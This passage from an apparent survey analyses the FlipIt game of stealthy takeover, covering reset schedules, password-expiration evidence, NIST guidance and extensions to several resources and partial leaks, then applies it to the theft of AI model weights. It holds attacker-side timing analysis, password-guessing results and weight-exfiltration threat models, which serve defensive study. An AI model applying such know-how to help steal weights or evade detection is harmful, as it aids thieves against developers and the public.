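For the cost ratios that matter here there are two solutions, although Van Dijk and colleagues call the solution unique. The defender's benefit peaks at the smaller solution and reaches a low point at the larger one, which lies between the peak and full deterrence. As $z$ grows beyond the low point, strikes become rarer, $\lambda$ approaches $1/k_1$ and the benefit rises towards $1-k_0/k_1$, which is what the defender gets by keeping the attacker out.

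So the defender does equally well at the peak and with full deterrence when $k_0$ is about 0.854 times $k_1$. If resets cost less than that, the defender should reset at rate $1/k_1$, and the attacker stays out. If they cost more, the defender should reset much less often and put up with an intruder part of the time.

For example, suppose each reset subtracts the value of one day of control from the defender's total, and each attack does the same to the attacker's. The smaller solution is $z=0.62$, so the defender resets every 7.7 days on average and the attacker strikes every 4.8 days. The defender has control only a quarter of the time and gets a benefit of 0.13, while the attacker gets 0.54. This is a poor result for the defender, but deterring the attacker would leave the defender with nothing, because the resets would use up all the value of control.

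### Adding a fixed wait

Exponential intervals are sometimes very short, and a reset an hour after the last one is usually wasted. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore tried a *delayed exponential* schedule, in which the defender waits a fixed time $\Delta$ after each reset and then an exponentially distributed time. By Theorem 9, a last-move attacker who strikes during the fixed wait knows that no reset can come before it ends, and so should wait until then, plus a further fixed time, before striking again. An attacker who strikes after the fixed wait should wait only the further time. Both sides make fewer moves under this schedule.

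The researchers had no formula for the resulting benefits, so they simulated the game. Each run lasted 100,000 time units, and they averaged ten runs for each pair of strategies. They searched fixed waits from 0 to 50 units and a range of rates for the random part. The reset cost was 5 units in nearly all cases. The table gives some of the defender's best results against a last-move attacker.

| Attack cost divided by reset cost | Benefit, exponential | Benefit, with a fixed wait | Increase |
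|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.082 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.156 | 23% |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.475 | 138% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.632 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.720 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.858 | 14% |

Van Dijk and colleagues found a gain of 15% to 140% across the cost ratios they tried. The gain is largest when an attack costs slightly more than a reset, because the fixed wait then makes deterrence much cheaper. In the third row, where an attack costs 6.25 units, purely random resets keep the attacker out if they come every 6.25 units on average. With a fixed wait of 4 units, the simulated attacker stayed out even though resets came only every 9.6 units on average.

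The bus passenger example from the basic game shows why. With exponential intervals, an attacker who strikes at a random moment keeps control for a full average interval. Adding a fixed wait makes the gaps more even, so the attacker gets only about two thirds of an average interval, while the random part still hides the next reset. Two thirds of 9.6 is 6.4, slightly more than 6.25, so the simulated deterrence probably depends partly on the whole-number time steps, and a real defender would have to reset a little more often. By 2013 nobody had shown which random schedule is best against a last-move attacker, and van Dijk and colleagues list this as an open problem.

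All of these theorems assume that players calculate perfectly, but people who choose their moves by hand may not. In *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, Nochenson and Grossklags (2013) had volunteers play against a computer and found that they improved with practice. Grossklags and Reitter (2014) then studied how familiarity with the task, willingness to take risks and enjoyment of effortful thinking affect a player's timing. These experiments are more relevant to an administrator who decides each week whether to reset than to a company whose software draws the reset times from a distribution.

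### Email passwords

Bowers and colleagues applied the theory to company email passwords. They took the attacker's cost from a 2008 report by the security company Symantec, which found stolen email passwords on sale for \$4 to \$30. The defender's cost came from a 2004 case study by the research firm Gartner, in which a help-desk call to reset a password cost a large drinks company about \$17. They assumed, purely for illustration, that control of an account is worth \$2 a day to either side. At that rate, a reset costs as much as 8.5 days of control is worth, and an attack costs as much as 2 to 15 days.

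Under a fixed 90-day policy, a last-move attacker buys the new password just after each change. The defender has no control in the long run and still pays for the resets, so the benefit is $-8.5/90$, or about $-0.09$. With exponential intervals at the best average rate, the benefit is always positive:

| Price of an attack | Average time between resets | Time between attacks | Defender's benefit per day | Attacker's benefit per day |
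|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$4 | 289 days | 35 days | \$0.06 | \$1.77 |
| \$10 | 116 days | 38 days | \$0.14 | \$1.46 |
| \$18 | 66 days | 42 days | \$0.27 | \$1.05 |
| \$20 | 10 days | no attacks | \$0.30 | \$0 |
| \$30 | 15 days | no attacks | \$0.87 | \$0 |

The defender's best plan changes abruptly between \$18 and \$20. At \$18, the best plan is to reset about every two months and tolerate the attacker most of the time. At \$20, it is to reset every 10 days and keep the attacker out.

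The positive benefits in the upper rows are small. At \$4 an attack, the defender controls the account only about 6% of the time. Deterrence is expensive too, because a \$17 reset every 10 days costs \$1.70 a day, while a day of control is worth \$2. Random timing still clearly helps at the old rate. If an attack costs \$10 and the company keeps its 90-day average but draws the intervals from an exponential distribution, the defender's share of control rises from zero to about 17%.

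A more serious problem with the example is that a password thief can check for a reset by trying the old password, whereas a last-move attacker in FlipIt has to launch a whole new attack to find out when the last reset was. If that check is free, the thief can make it every hour and buy the new password as soon as the old one stops working. Each purchase then gives control for, on average, the full interval between resets, and the thief has control nearly all the time unless resets are frequent enough to deter the purchases. Random intervals are no better than regular ones against such a thief. Bowers and colleagues mention a variant with a separate checking move and note that each check adds to the risk of detection, because many systems log failed logins. So randomising the dates protects an email account only if someone is watching those logs.

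### Ten thousand keys

The second case Bowers and colleagues consider is a company with 10,000 authentication keys, each of which opens one employee's directory of documents. Replacing a key costs about \$1. An attack costs \$10,000 and, in the worst case, gives the attacker every key without anyone noticing. They assume that each stolen key is worth \$4 a year to the attacker and costs the company \$200 a year.

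If the company replaces every key at intervals of $u$ years, an attacker who strikes just after a replacement has all the keys for the whole interval. The attack is unprofitable if

$$4\times 10{,}000\times u<10{,}000,$$

which means $u<1/4$. Replacing the keys at least every three months therefore keeps a rational attacker out, at a cost of \$4 per key per year to protect \$200. Against an attacker who doesn't know the replacement dates, every six months is enough and the cost falls to \$2.

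The company could get the same saving by staggering the replacements. If it spreads them evenly over the interval, an attacker who takes all 10,000 keys at once finds some of them about to expire and others brand new. On average a stolen key works for half the interval, whatever day the attacker chooses, so six months is again enough. (This is a small extension of the example and does not come from Bowers and colleagues.)

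Detection also helps. In a second version of the case, a cloud provider manages the keys and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the theft of any one of them. An attacker who steals all 10,000 has only a 37% chance of escaping notice, and the keys are worthless if the provider notices. The company can then wait 248 days between replacements, which costs \$1.47 per key per year.

This reasoning depends on the documents changing. Bowers and colleagues specify that employees continuously update, create and remove them, so a key that works for twice as long is worth about twice as much. If the directories instead held a finished archive, which model weights resemble much more closely, the attacker could copy everything on the first day. The gain would then be a fixed sum, and the attack would pay whenever that sum exceeded \$10,000. The interval $u$ would no longer appear in the condition, so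 replacing the keys every week would not deter anyone.

The \$200 figure has the same weakness. It comes from an estimate by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, that a breach costs a company about \$204 per stolen credit card record. That is a one-off loss, which Bowers and colleagues turn into a yearly one by assumption.

Security practitioners have drawn the same distinction between lasting access and a single theft. In *Changing Passwords*, Schneier sees no reason to change the password for an encrypted file unless you suspect that someone has it. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) quotes a 2006 blog post by S. Alexander that defends regular password changes. Alexander concedes that they don't help against an attacker who wants to do all the damage immediately.

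### Whether a new password keeps the thief out

FlipIt also assumes that a reset restores secrecy, so the attacker has to repeat the full effort of the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested this for passwords. The University of North Carolina made its staff and students change their passwords every three months, and it gave the researchers 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts. The researchers recovered 31,075 passwords, first by standard cracking methods and then by using those they had found to guess others from the same account. That gave them 7,752 accounts with a known password and at least one later password.

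For each account, the researchers picked a known password and a later one at random, then tried to turn the first into the second by applying small changes that people commonly make, such as replacing a 1 with a 2, capitalising a letter or moving a block of digits to the front. The most successful search applied up to three changes at a time from a list of 534. Using four fifths of the accounts, an algorithm learned the best order in which to try the changes, and the researchers tested that order on the remaining fifth.

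An attacker who could test unlimited guesses found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. A live login page allows only a few guesses before the system locks the account, but in the study five guesses were enough for 13% of accounts and ten for 18%.

The three seconds reflect an old, fast method of scrambling passwords, but a slower one would not help much. A successful search needed only about 8,400 guesses on average, so at a tenth of a second per guess it would still take less than 15 minutes.

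The 41% may be too high for the university as a whole, because the sample leaves out accounts in which the researchers couldn't crack any password, and the owners of those accounts may also have chosen new passwords more carefully. But strong passwords weren't reliably safer. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the accounts by estimated password strength, the search succeeded in 54% of the weakest fifth, 22% of the next fifth and 40% to 44% of each of the other three.

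Suppose each reset shuts the attacker out with probability $p$, independently of the others. An attacker who strikes just after a reset then keeps control for $\delta_0/p$ on average instead of $\delta_0$, and the drop-out threshold rises from $1/k_1$ to $1/(pk_1)$. With $p=0.59$, the defender would have to reset about 70% more often. But the failures are not independent. Among people who had already made one of these small changes to an earlier password, the search succeeded 63% of the time. Someone who adds 1 to the last digit every time never shuts the attacker out, however often the company demands a new password.

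Regular changes might still help against an attacker who doesn't have the password yet. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) concluded in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies* that this benefit is minor at best. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it. If the owner picks a new random password each quarter, the attacker has a one in four chance each quarter, and the probability of at least one success in the year is $1-(3/4)^4$, or 68%. However frequent the changes, the probability stays above $1-1/e$, or about 63%. If the attacker can try just 1% of the possible passwords in a year, quarterly changes make almost no difference.

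This calculation measures only whether the attacker ever gets in, while FlipIt measures how long the attacker stays. A truly new password ends the intrusion. The analysis by Chiasson and van Oorschot therefore removes one common argument for regular password changes, and the results of Zhang and colleagues weaken the separate argument that FlipIt relies on.

### NIST's change of advice

Regular password changes had been standard practice since at least 1985, when the US Department of Defense published a guideline on managing passwords. The main reversal came in 2017, when *Special Publication 800-63B* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised organisations not to require periodic changes, but to force a change if there is evidence of compromise. US federal bodies follow NIST's guidelines, and many companies copy them.

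NIST's official FAQ on its *Digital Identity Guidelines* gives two reasons against scheduled password changes. People choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and the replacements are often predictable variations that an attacker can guess. Zhang and colleagues had measured this predictability.

The 2017 wording was "should not", which in NIST's usage discourages something without forbidding it. By August 2024, a draft of the next edition had changed this to "shall not", a strict requirement. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) asked NIST to add a sentence saying that passwords shall not expire, because many security professionals still believed NIST recommended expiry. The final version, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), omits that sentence but keeps the prohibition and the requirement to force a password change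 after evidence of a compromise.

This challenges one of the model's inputs but not its logic. FlipIt calculates how often to reset, assuming that each reset restores secrecy and each new attack has cost $k_1$. When someone creates a password by altering the last one, the reset often fails to restore secrecy, and the second attack takes a handful of guesses. With those facts as inputs, forced changes give a poor return in the model too.

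NIST's rule does not solve the problem that FlipIt was designed for. If a thief uses a password quietly and nobody finds evidence of it, the rule never requires a change. The guideline relies on other protections, including longer passwords, limits on failed guesses and, for more sensitive systems, a second proof of identity such as a physical security key.

The same guideline also requires periodic resets of the temporary secret that a system issues at login to keep a user logged in. This secret must expire, and at NIST's highest security level users must log in again at least every 12 hours, whether or not anyone suspects an intruder. A computer generates each secret at random, so an old one doesn't help an attacker guess the next.

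NIST makes clear in its answers that its password advice applies only to human users, so it doesn't cover the keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other. The evidence from the University of North Carolina doesn't apply to those keys either, if software generates each one afresh. FlipIt's assumption that a reset restores secrecy is much more reasonable for such keys, as long as the intruder has no other way into the system that would let them read the new key.

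## Extensions from 2013 to 2025: slow attacks, several resources and leaks that cannot be undone

The basic FlipIt game assumes that a reset restores secrecy, attacks succeed instantly, the attacker can't see resets, there is only one resource, and players value future control as much as present control. Later researchers dropped these assumptions one or two at a time, which changed some of the advice on resecuring.

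### Attacks that take time

An attacker who reads a company's email every day will notice a password change at the next login, and breaking back in may take days or weeks. *Mitigating Covert Compromises* (Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, 2013) adds both facts to the game. The attacker sees every reset as it happens, but the defender still cannot see the attacker's moves. An attack takes a random time to succeed and fails if the defender resets before then.

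Let $F(t)$ be the probability that an attack succeeds within $t$ days. If resets come at regular intervals of $\delta$ days, waiting only shortens the time the attacker has left, so the attacker should start immediately after each reset or not attack at all. An attacker who starts immediately has control $t$ days after the reset with probability $F(t)$. The average time in control per interval is therefore

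$$\int_0^\delta F(t)\,dt.$$

The defender wants to minimise this loss plus the reset cost $k_0$, averaged over the interval. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\delta F(\delta)-\int_0^\delta F(t)\,dt=k_0.$$

The left side never decreases as $\delta$ grows. Laszka and colleagues prove that if the equation has a solution, the defender's only best response is to reset at exactly that interval, and that if it has none, the defender should never reset.

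Suppose the attack time is exponentially distributed with an average of 10 days, and the defender counts each reset as equivalent to losing one day of control. The best interval between resets is about 5.3 days, and the attacker has control 22% of the time. The equation in this case is the one in Theorem 7 of van Dijk and colleagues with the attacker and defender swapped, because a defender facing break-ins that finish at random is in the same position as an attacker facing random resets.

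This reverses the earlier advice to reset at random times against an attacker who can learn the schedule. Random timing helps in FlipIt because a last-move attacker doesn't know when they have lost control. An attacker who sees each reset as it happens starts again at once whatever the schedule, so random timing no longer helps.

Unequal intervals then hurt the defender. A long interval gives the attacker time to finish the attack and stay in control, while a short one usually ends before the attack succeeds. Doubling an interval therefore more than doubles the attacker's time in control. With the same 10-day average attack time, regular resets every 10 days leave the attacker in control 37% of the time. If half the intervals last 2 days and half last 18, that share rises to 49% with the same number of resets.

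Random resets can still help against someone who stores a stolen password for later use and may not notice when it stops working.

Slow attacks are also easier to deter. An attacker loses by attacking when the integral above is less than the attack cost $k_1$. If $k_1$ equals the value of a day and a half of control, deterring an instant attack requires resets less than a day and a half apart, but resets every six days are enough to deter an attack that takes 10 days on average.

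### Background attacks make deterrence credible

Laszka and colleagues also include attackers who don't care whom they hit, such as criminals who infect any computer they can and use it to send spam. These break-ins arrive as a Poisson process whose rate doesn't depend on the defender's schedule.

Such attackers can solve a problem in the basic game, where a defender who had driven the attacker away would stop resetting and the attacker would return. With spammers still present, the defender has a reason to keep resetting. If the resets that make sense against spammers alone are frequent enough to deter the targeted attacker too, the game has an equilibrium in which the defender resets regularly and the targeted attacker never moves. If they are too infrequent, the same problem arises and there may be no equilibrium.

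A defender who can commit to a schedule does much better. In the paper's main example, an average attack takes one unit of time, each reset or attack counts as a loss of one unit of control for the player who makes it, and the background attackers do a tenth as much damage as the targeted one. A defender who does nothing loses 1.1 per unit of time. In equilibrium, the defender resets about every 4 units and still loses 1.08. A defender who announces a schedule with resets slightly more often than every 1.84 units keeps the targeted attacker out and loses only 0.60. Laszka and colleagues conclude that defenders should publish their schedules, contrary to the usual instinct to keep them secret.

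### Several servers, and secrets split between them

*FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) replaces the single resource with several. In one version the attacker needs to hold all of them at once, and in the other any one is enough. Each player pays separately for every resource they take, and attacks are again instantaneous.

Consider the "all" version with servers that the defender resets at random times, and an attacker who takes every server in one coordinated strike, also at random times. Suppose the attacker strikes as often, on average, as the defender resets each server. The attacker's share of control depends heavily on whether the defender resets the servers together:

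| Number of servers | Defender resets them together | Defender resets each at independent times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% |

Both schedules have the same number of resets. After a strike, the attacker loses control as soon as the defender resets any one server. With five independent schedules, the first reset comes five times sooner on average.

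If the attacker needs only one server, any one of them, the defender has to hold them all and should reset them together. With five servers, equal rates and an attacker who strikes each server separately, the defender has full control 17% of the time by resetting them together and only 3% by resetting them independently. Laszka and colleagues therefore advise companies to replace cryptographic keys at different times if an attacker needs all of them, and at the same time if an attacker needs just one.

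Regular intervals still do well against an attacker who doesn't learn the reset dates. The researchers used a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the best attack on two resources that the defender resets at rates 1 and 3. The attacker's benefit was 0.265 against Poisson resets but only 0.047 against regular ones with random phases. Against the Poisson resets, the best attack took the frequently reset resource once on its own in each cycle, then took both together.

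A secret split across servers fits the "all" version only if the servers renew all their shares whenever the defender resets any one server, as in the proactive schemes of the 1990s. Otherwise an attacker could collect the shares one at a time. Merlevede and colleagues mention a later version of the game in which the attacker needs some threshold number of resources, which would match a secret that any $k$ of $n$ shares can reconstruct.

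Even with renewal, the share of time an attacker is in control is the wrong measure for a secret that never changes. In an invented example that is not from the FlipThem paper, an attacker breaks into each of three servers separately, every 100 days on average, and the defender resets each server at random times, every 10 days on average. If the resets are independent, the attacker holds all three servers at once for less than seven hours a year on average, which is excellent protection for a resource the attacker has to keep holding. But the attacker can expect to hold all three for the first time after about 13 years, and then knows the secret permanently. The expected wait is about 8 years if the defender resets the servers together, and 100 days if there is only one server.

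Splitting the secret across servers and staggering their resets therefore delay the first theft considerably, but only if the attacker has to break into each server separately. FlipThem also allows a coordinated attack that takes every server at once, and the first such attack reveals the secret no matter how the defender schedules the resets.

### FlipLeakage: partial leaks and incomplete resets

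FlipIt treats control as all or nothing and a reset as complete. *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) drops both assumptions. Its attacker collects information during the attack and keeps some of those gains after the defender resets.

The defender resets every $\delta$ days. The attacker sees each reset and starts again immediately. A complete takeover takes $T$ days, during which the attacker's share of the resource rises linearly to 100%. After a reset, the attacker retains a fraction $r$ ($\alpha$ in Farhang and Grossklags) of the share they held just before it. The reset is perfect if $r=0$ and achieves nothing if $r=1$.

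The attacker also receives a lump sum $I$ on completing the takeover, then earns $b$ per day until the next reset. The researchers give the example of a stolen encryption key. The lump sum is the value of messages the attacker had already collected and can now read, and the daily income comes from new messages.

There are two cases, depending on whether the attacker finishes before the next reset. If $T<\delta$, the payoffs for one interval are

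$$\text{attacker: } \frac{(1+r)T}{2}+I+b(\delta-T)-k_1,\qquad \text{defender: } \frac{(1-r)T}{2}-k_0.$$

If $T\ge\delta$, there is no lump sum and no period of complete control, and the payoffs are

$$\text{attacker: } \frac{(1+r)\delta^2}{2T}-k_1,\qquad \text{defender: } \delta-\frac{(1+r)\delta^2}{2T}-k_0.$$

Dividing by $\delta$ turns these into benefits per day.

For example, suppose resets come every 10 days and the attacker retains 40% of the resource after each. If a takeover takes 5 days, the attacker starts an interval with 40%, has all of it by day 5 and keeps it until day 10. The defender gets the equivalent of 1.5 days of control, minus the reset cost. If a takeover takes 20 days, the attacker has reached 50% when the reset comes. The reset cuts that to 20%, and it climbs back to 50% by the next one. The attacker holds 35% on average, and the defender gets the equivalent of 6.5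 days, minus the reset cost.

The defender knows neither $T$ nor $r$. Farhang and Grossklags take $T$ to be exponentially distributed with rate $\mu$ and $r$ to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They draw both values once and keep them fixed throughout the game. With $\mu=0.3$, so that an average takeover takes 3.3 units of time, they report that the defender's best reset interval is 0.87 units if a reset costs 0.2 and 1.47 units if it costs 0.4. At costs of 0.7, 1 and 1.5, the defender's benefit is negative at every interval, so the defender gives up.

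These figures come from an equation that doesn't quite match the derivative of the payoffs. Working directly from the payoffs gives

$$\mu k_0=\frac{1-(1+x)e^{-x}}{4}+\frac{3x^2}{4}\int_x^\infty\frac{e^{-s}}{s}\,ds,\qquad x=\mu\delta.$$

The best intervals are then 0.88 and 1.57, and the defender gives up only when a reset costs more than about 0.92. In general, the defender should still reset less often if resets cost more, reset more often if attacks are faster, and give up if attacks are fast enough.

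If an attack costs less than the attacker expects to earn in one interval, including the lump sum, then in equilibrium the defender resets at the best interval and the attacker restarts after every reset. If it costs more, there is no equilibrium in fixed strategies because, as in the basic game, a defender who has deterred the attacker would stop resetting. If resetting is never worthwhile for the defender, the attacker takes over once and stays.

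Frequent resets can discourage even an attacker who wants only the lump sum. With $\mu=0.3$ and resets every 0.87 units, a takeover has a 23% chance of finishing before the next reset. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 4.3 on average, so the lump sum has to be worth more than about 4.3 times the cost of one attempt. Halving the interval raises that threshold to about 8 times the cost. Resets deter the attacker in this way only if the attacker has to pay the full cost again after each one, which is doubtful when a reset leaves a foothold behind.

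### Why FlipLeakage does not describe a permanent theft

Farhang and Grossklags say that the defender cannot undo leaks that have already happened, but their payoff formula captures this only partly. An attacker who needs 20 days to take the whole resource and faces a reset every 10 has half of it by the first reset. Even if they keep all of that half after the reset ($r=1$), under the formula they stay at exactly half for the rest of the game. But someone stealing a large file this way would copy the second half in the next interval and have the whole file.

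An attacker who finishes before each reset also collects the lump sum $I$ in every interval. This makes sense for an encryption key that the defender replaces, since each new key opens a new set of messages. But a second copy of an unchanged file adds almost nothing to the first.

The defender suffers no matching loss, because $I$ appears only in the attacker's payoff. A larger reward for a complete takeover can make the attacker more willing to attack, but it doesn't change the defender's best reset interval. After the next reset, the defender is back in the same position as before the takeover.

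Penalizing the defender a fixed amount for each takeover would not fix this. An attacker who has completed a takeover can't complete another until the defender resets, so the defender would incur fewer penalties by resetting less often and leaving the attacker in place.

Suppose the attack time is still exponentially distributed, with an average of 100 days, but each attempt takes a new random time, a change that Farhang and Grossklags leave to future work. An attack that has run for a month is then no nearer to success than one that has just begun, so a reset that interrupts it destroys no progress. The probability that the attacker has not succeeded after 100 days is 37%, whether the defender resets every day or never. Resets can reduce the time an attacker spends in control after succeeding, but they can delay the first success only if the attack involves work that the reset undoes, such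 as copying a large file.

None of the games covered here has an *absorbing state*, one that the attacker can reach and the defender can never reverse. The closest may be a variant by Pham and Cid, described in a survey by Merlevede and colleagues. Each move makes it more expensive for the opponent to take the resource back, so the contest effectively ends after a limited number of moves. But the resource still belongs to whoever moved last, and an attacker who loses it keeps no part of it.

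Adding an absorbing state to FlipIt would not be enough, because FlipIt's players maximise long-run averages, which a single loss does not affect. The defender would have no reason to spend money on delaying a billion-dollar theft, even by a century.

### Giving more weight to early losses

Economists usually deal with this by *discounting*, which gives gains and losses less weight the later they come. Merlevede and colleagues apply it to FlipIt by multiplying the value of control and the cost of moves at time $t$ by $e^{-\rho t}$, where $\rho$ is the discount rate. Permanent control is then worth a finite amount, equal to $1/\rho$ days of control at today's value, and what happens early in the game matters.

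This favours the defender, who holds the resource at the start, when it is most valuable. It also makes every move less attractive, because a move lowers a player's payoff immediately and raises it only later. The defender's best response is therefore to reset less often.

The effect is easiest to calculate when both players move as Poisson processes. If the defender's rate is $\alpha_0$, the attacker's is $\alpha_1$ and both discount at rate $\rho$, the defender's benefit is

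$$\beta_0=1-\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1+\rho}-k_0\alpha_0.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate,

$$\alpha_0=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_1}{k_0}}-\alpha_1-\rho,$$

or zero if this is negative. Discounting thus lowers the best reset rate by exactly the discount rate.

Discounting at ordinary interest rates barely changes the best reset interval. If an attack comes every 50 days and the defender gives up the equivalent of one day of control with each reset, the defender should reset every 8.2 days without discounting. A discount rate of 5% a year lengthens this interval by less than 15 minutes. Discounting matters much more when the resource loses value quickly. If its value halves every two weeks, the best interval is about 14 days.

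Discounting also makes deterrence possible without resets. Since permanent control is worth only $1/\rho$, an attack that costs at least that much is never worthwhile, even if the defender does nothing. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the attack would have to cost at least as much as ten years of control is worth without discounting. Unlike the drop-out thresholds in the basic game, this result holds even if the defender can't take anything back. A defender can raise the cost of an attack by making break-ins harder.

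The undiscounted game has one equilibrium, but with discounting there can be as many as three. In one of the paper's examples, the defender cares mostly about the near future and the attacker is much more patient. In one equilibrium, the defender never resets, and the attacker moves after a while and takes the resource for good. Each gets about 90% of the value they could get by holding the resource for the whole game. The two other equilibria, in which the defender does reset, are worse for both.

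The theorem that regular intervals beat every other renewal schedule also no longer holds. An attacker facing Poisson resets still does better with regular moves than with Poisson moves, but Merlevede and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to an earlier start. A player who moves every 10 days with a random phase makes the first move after 5 days on average, compared with 10 for a Poisson player with the same rate.

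If a resource is losing value, equal intervals are an odd choice, since each reset protects less than the last. In *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing*, Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues therefore space the moves so that the resource yields the same amount of value between one move and the next. Suppose a resource loses half its value every year, and the defender resets it each time it has yielded another fifth of its total lifetime value, starting halfway through the first fifth. The five resets come after about 2, 6, 12, 21 and 40 months. A defender following such a plan makes only a limited number of resets, however long the game lasts.

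Discounting makes the date of a loss matter, as any model of permanent theft must, but it doesn't make the theft permanent. In both of these games, a defender who resets gets back everything the resource is still worth.

### Insiders and players who learn

*BG-FlipIn* adds an insider who takes part of the value of the resource while the defender controls it. The insider may be stealing for profit, working for the attacker or careless, and the defender doesn't know which. When the defender is the faster player, the best reset rate remains $1/(2k_1)$, because it depends on the attacker's break-even point, which the insider doesn't change. With move costs of 1 day for the defender and 1.5 for the attacker, the defender still resets every three days if a careless insider leaks 20% of the value. But the defender's benefit falls from 0.33 to 0.13, and no change in the schedule would recover the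 difference. When the defender is the slower player, the reset rate falls in proportion to the square of the share of the value that the insider leaves. The insider reduces the defender's income at a steady rate, so the model doesn't cover an employee who leaves with a complete copy of the weights.

Oakley and Oprea (2019), in *QFlip*, study a player who starts with no knowledge of the opponent's strategy and learns it during the game. The player uses *reinforcement learning*, a trial-and-error method that favours actions that have earned rewards before. A successful takeover earns a reward, a wasted move brings a penalty, and each move reveals when the opponent last moved. Oakley and Oprea prove that against an opponent who moves at regular intervals, the learner eventually finds the best reply, which is to move immediately after each of the opponent's moves. In simulations where the opponent's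 waiting times were spread evenly over a range, the learner earned about 15% more than an older strategy that knew that distribution in advance.

Either side could use this method, but it suits an attacker better. An attacker can learn a regular reset schedule by breaking in repeatedly, without a leaked policy document or an informant. A defender has to lose the resource many times to find a good schedule this way. Those losses are acceptable for a password, but not for anything a thief needs to steal only once.

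## Model weights, from 2024: why one permanent copy breaks the model

One leak is enough to lose control of a model's weights permanently. The weights of a powerful language model from Meta leaked online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites both episodes and counts at least one as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

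Developers already had a commercial reason to guard their weights. RAND's researchers add that future models might be dangerous enough to threaten national security, and they urge developers to prepare for attacks by governments as well as criminals. They focus on the weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the work of building the model. They quote training costs of \$78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly \$200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief may also be able to infer the model's architecture from the weights.

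RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights or imitate a model, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Eight are probably beyond criminals and disgruntled employees but feasible for the most capable attackers, such as states. RAND defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets requirements for the top level, which it describes as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

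The leading developers are well short of that. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a 4 December *Financial Times* report on security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter placed both at or just below level 3, which keeps out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

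Anthropic's own statements support the same conclusion, though. Anthropic designed its current security standard, ASL-3, to protect weights against non-state attackers. In its August 2026 risk report, the company treats sophisticated insiders and government hackers with previously unknown attack methods as out of scope, and adds that no leading developer can yet stop them. A cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten of the company's controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a rule that only approved programs may run. Only one resembles periodic resecuring, the requirement that privileged users of the company's cloud systems prove their identity again every hour.

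Stealing weights is different from *distillation*, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were doing this to American models. Distillation requires only the model's answers and produces an imitation, while an intruder who copies the weights has the original model.

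Nobody seems to have published a FlipIt analysis of model weights. Later work on the game has mostly kept to its original uses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020), for example, lists hijacked computers and stolen keys as its applications. The closest work on weights is probably *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which describes a game where an intruder with full control of the server running the model tries to smuggle the weights out, and the developer tries to detect it. The large size of the weights and the predictability of the server's normal work help the developer, but the intruder can hide among an enormous number of ordinary requests. Unlike in FlipIt, the players don't repeatedly take control from each other.

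Stealing a finished model is also a "one-time mission", which van Dijk and colleagues excluded when they applied FlipIt to long hacking campaigns. Several parts of the game don't work for such a theft, and fixing one tends to expose a problem in another.

### Both sides can have the weights

In FlipIt exactly one player controls the resource at any moment, so the control shares add up to one. Adding the two players' benefits therefore gives

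$$\beta_0+\beta_1=1-k_0\alpha_0-k_1\alpha_1.$$

The players divide a fixed amount of control, and their moves use some of it up.

Weights are different because the developer and the thief can both have them. After a theft, the developer still has its file and its customers notice nothing. The thief runs the same model somewhere else and may pass it on to any number of others. If the thief publishes the weights, guarding the developer's own copy no longer keeps them secret.

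The thief's gain also doesn't reduce the developer's use of the model. But the developer may lose customers to a competitor that has the same model for free, and other people may suffer if the thief uses it for cyberattacks. These losses need not be close in size to the thief's gain. For example, someone who steals a model out of curiosity and posts it online gains very little but might do enormous harm.

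We can try to repair this by redefining control. Suppose the developer "controls" the weights until someone else has a complete copy, and the attacker controls them from then on. This makes control all or nothing again. An incomplete copy doesn't count, which fits the assumption in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole. But under this definition, a developer who loses control can never get it back.

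### No way back from a copy

A simple diagram of FlipIt has two circles, labeled "defender in control" and "attacker in control". An arrow from the first to the second represents the attacker's move, and an arrow back represents the defender's.

For weights, the diagram has three circles labelled "no intruder", "foothold" and "copied". A break-in moves the system from "no intruder" to "foothold", and a reset moves it back. When the intruder finishes copying the weights, the system moves from "foothold" to "copied". No arrow leads out of "copied", so it is an absorbing state.

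If copying is instant, an intruder spends no time in the "foothold" circle before reaching "copied". The diagram then has only two circles, joined by a one-way arrow, and no longer includes the defender's move.

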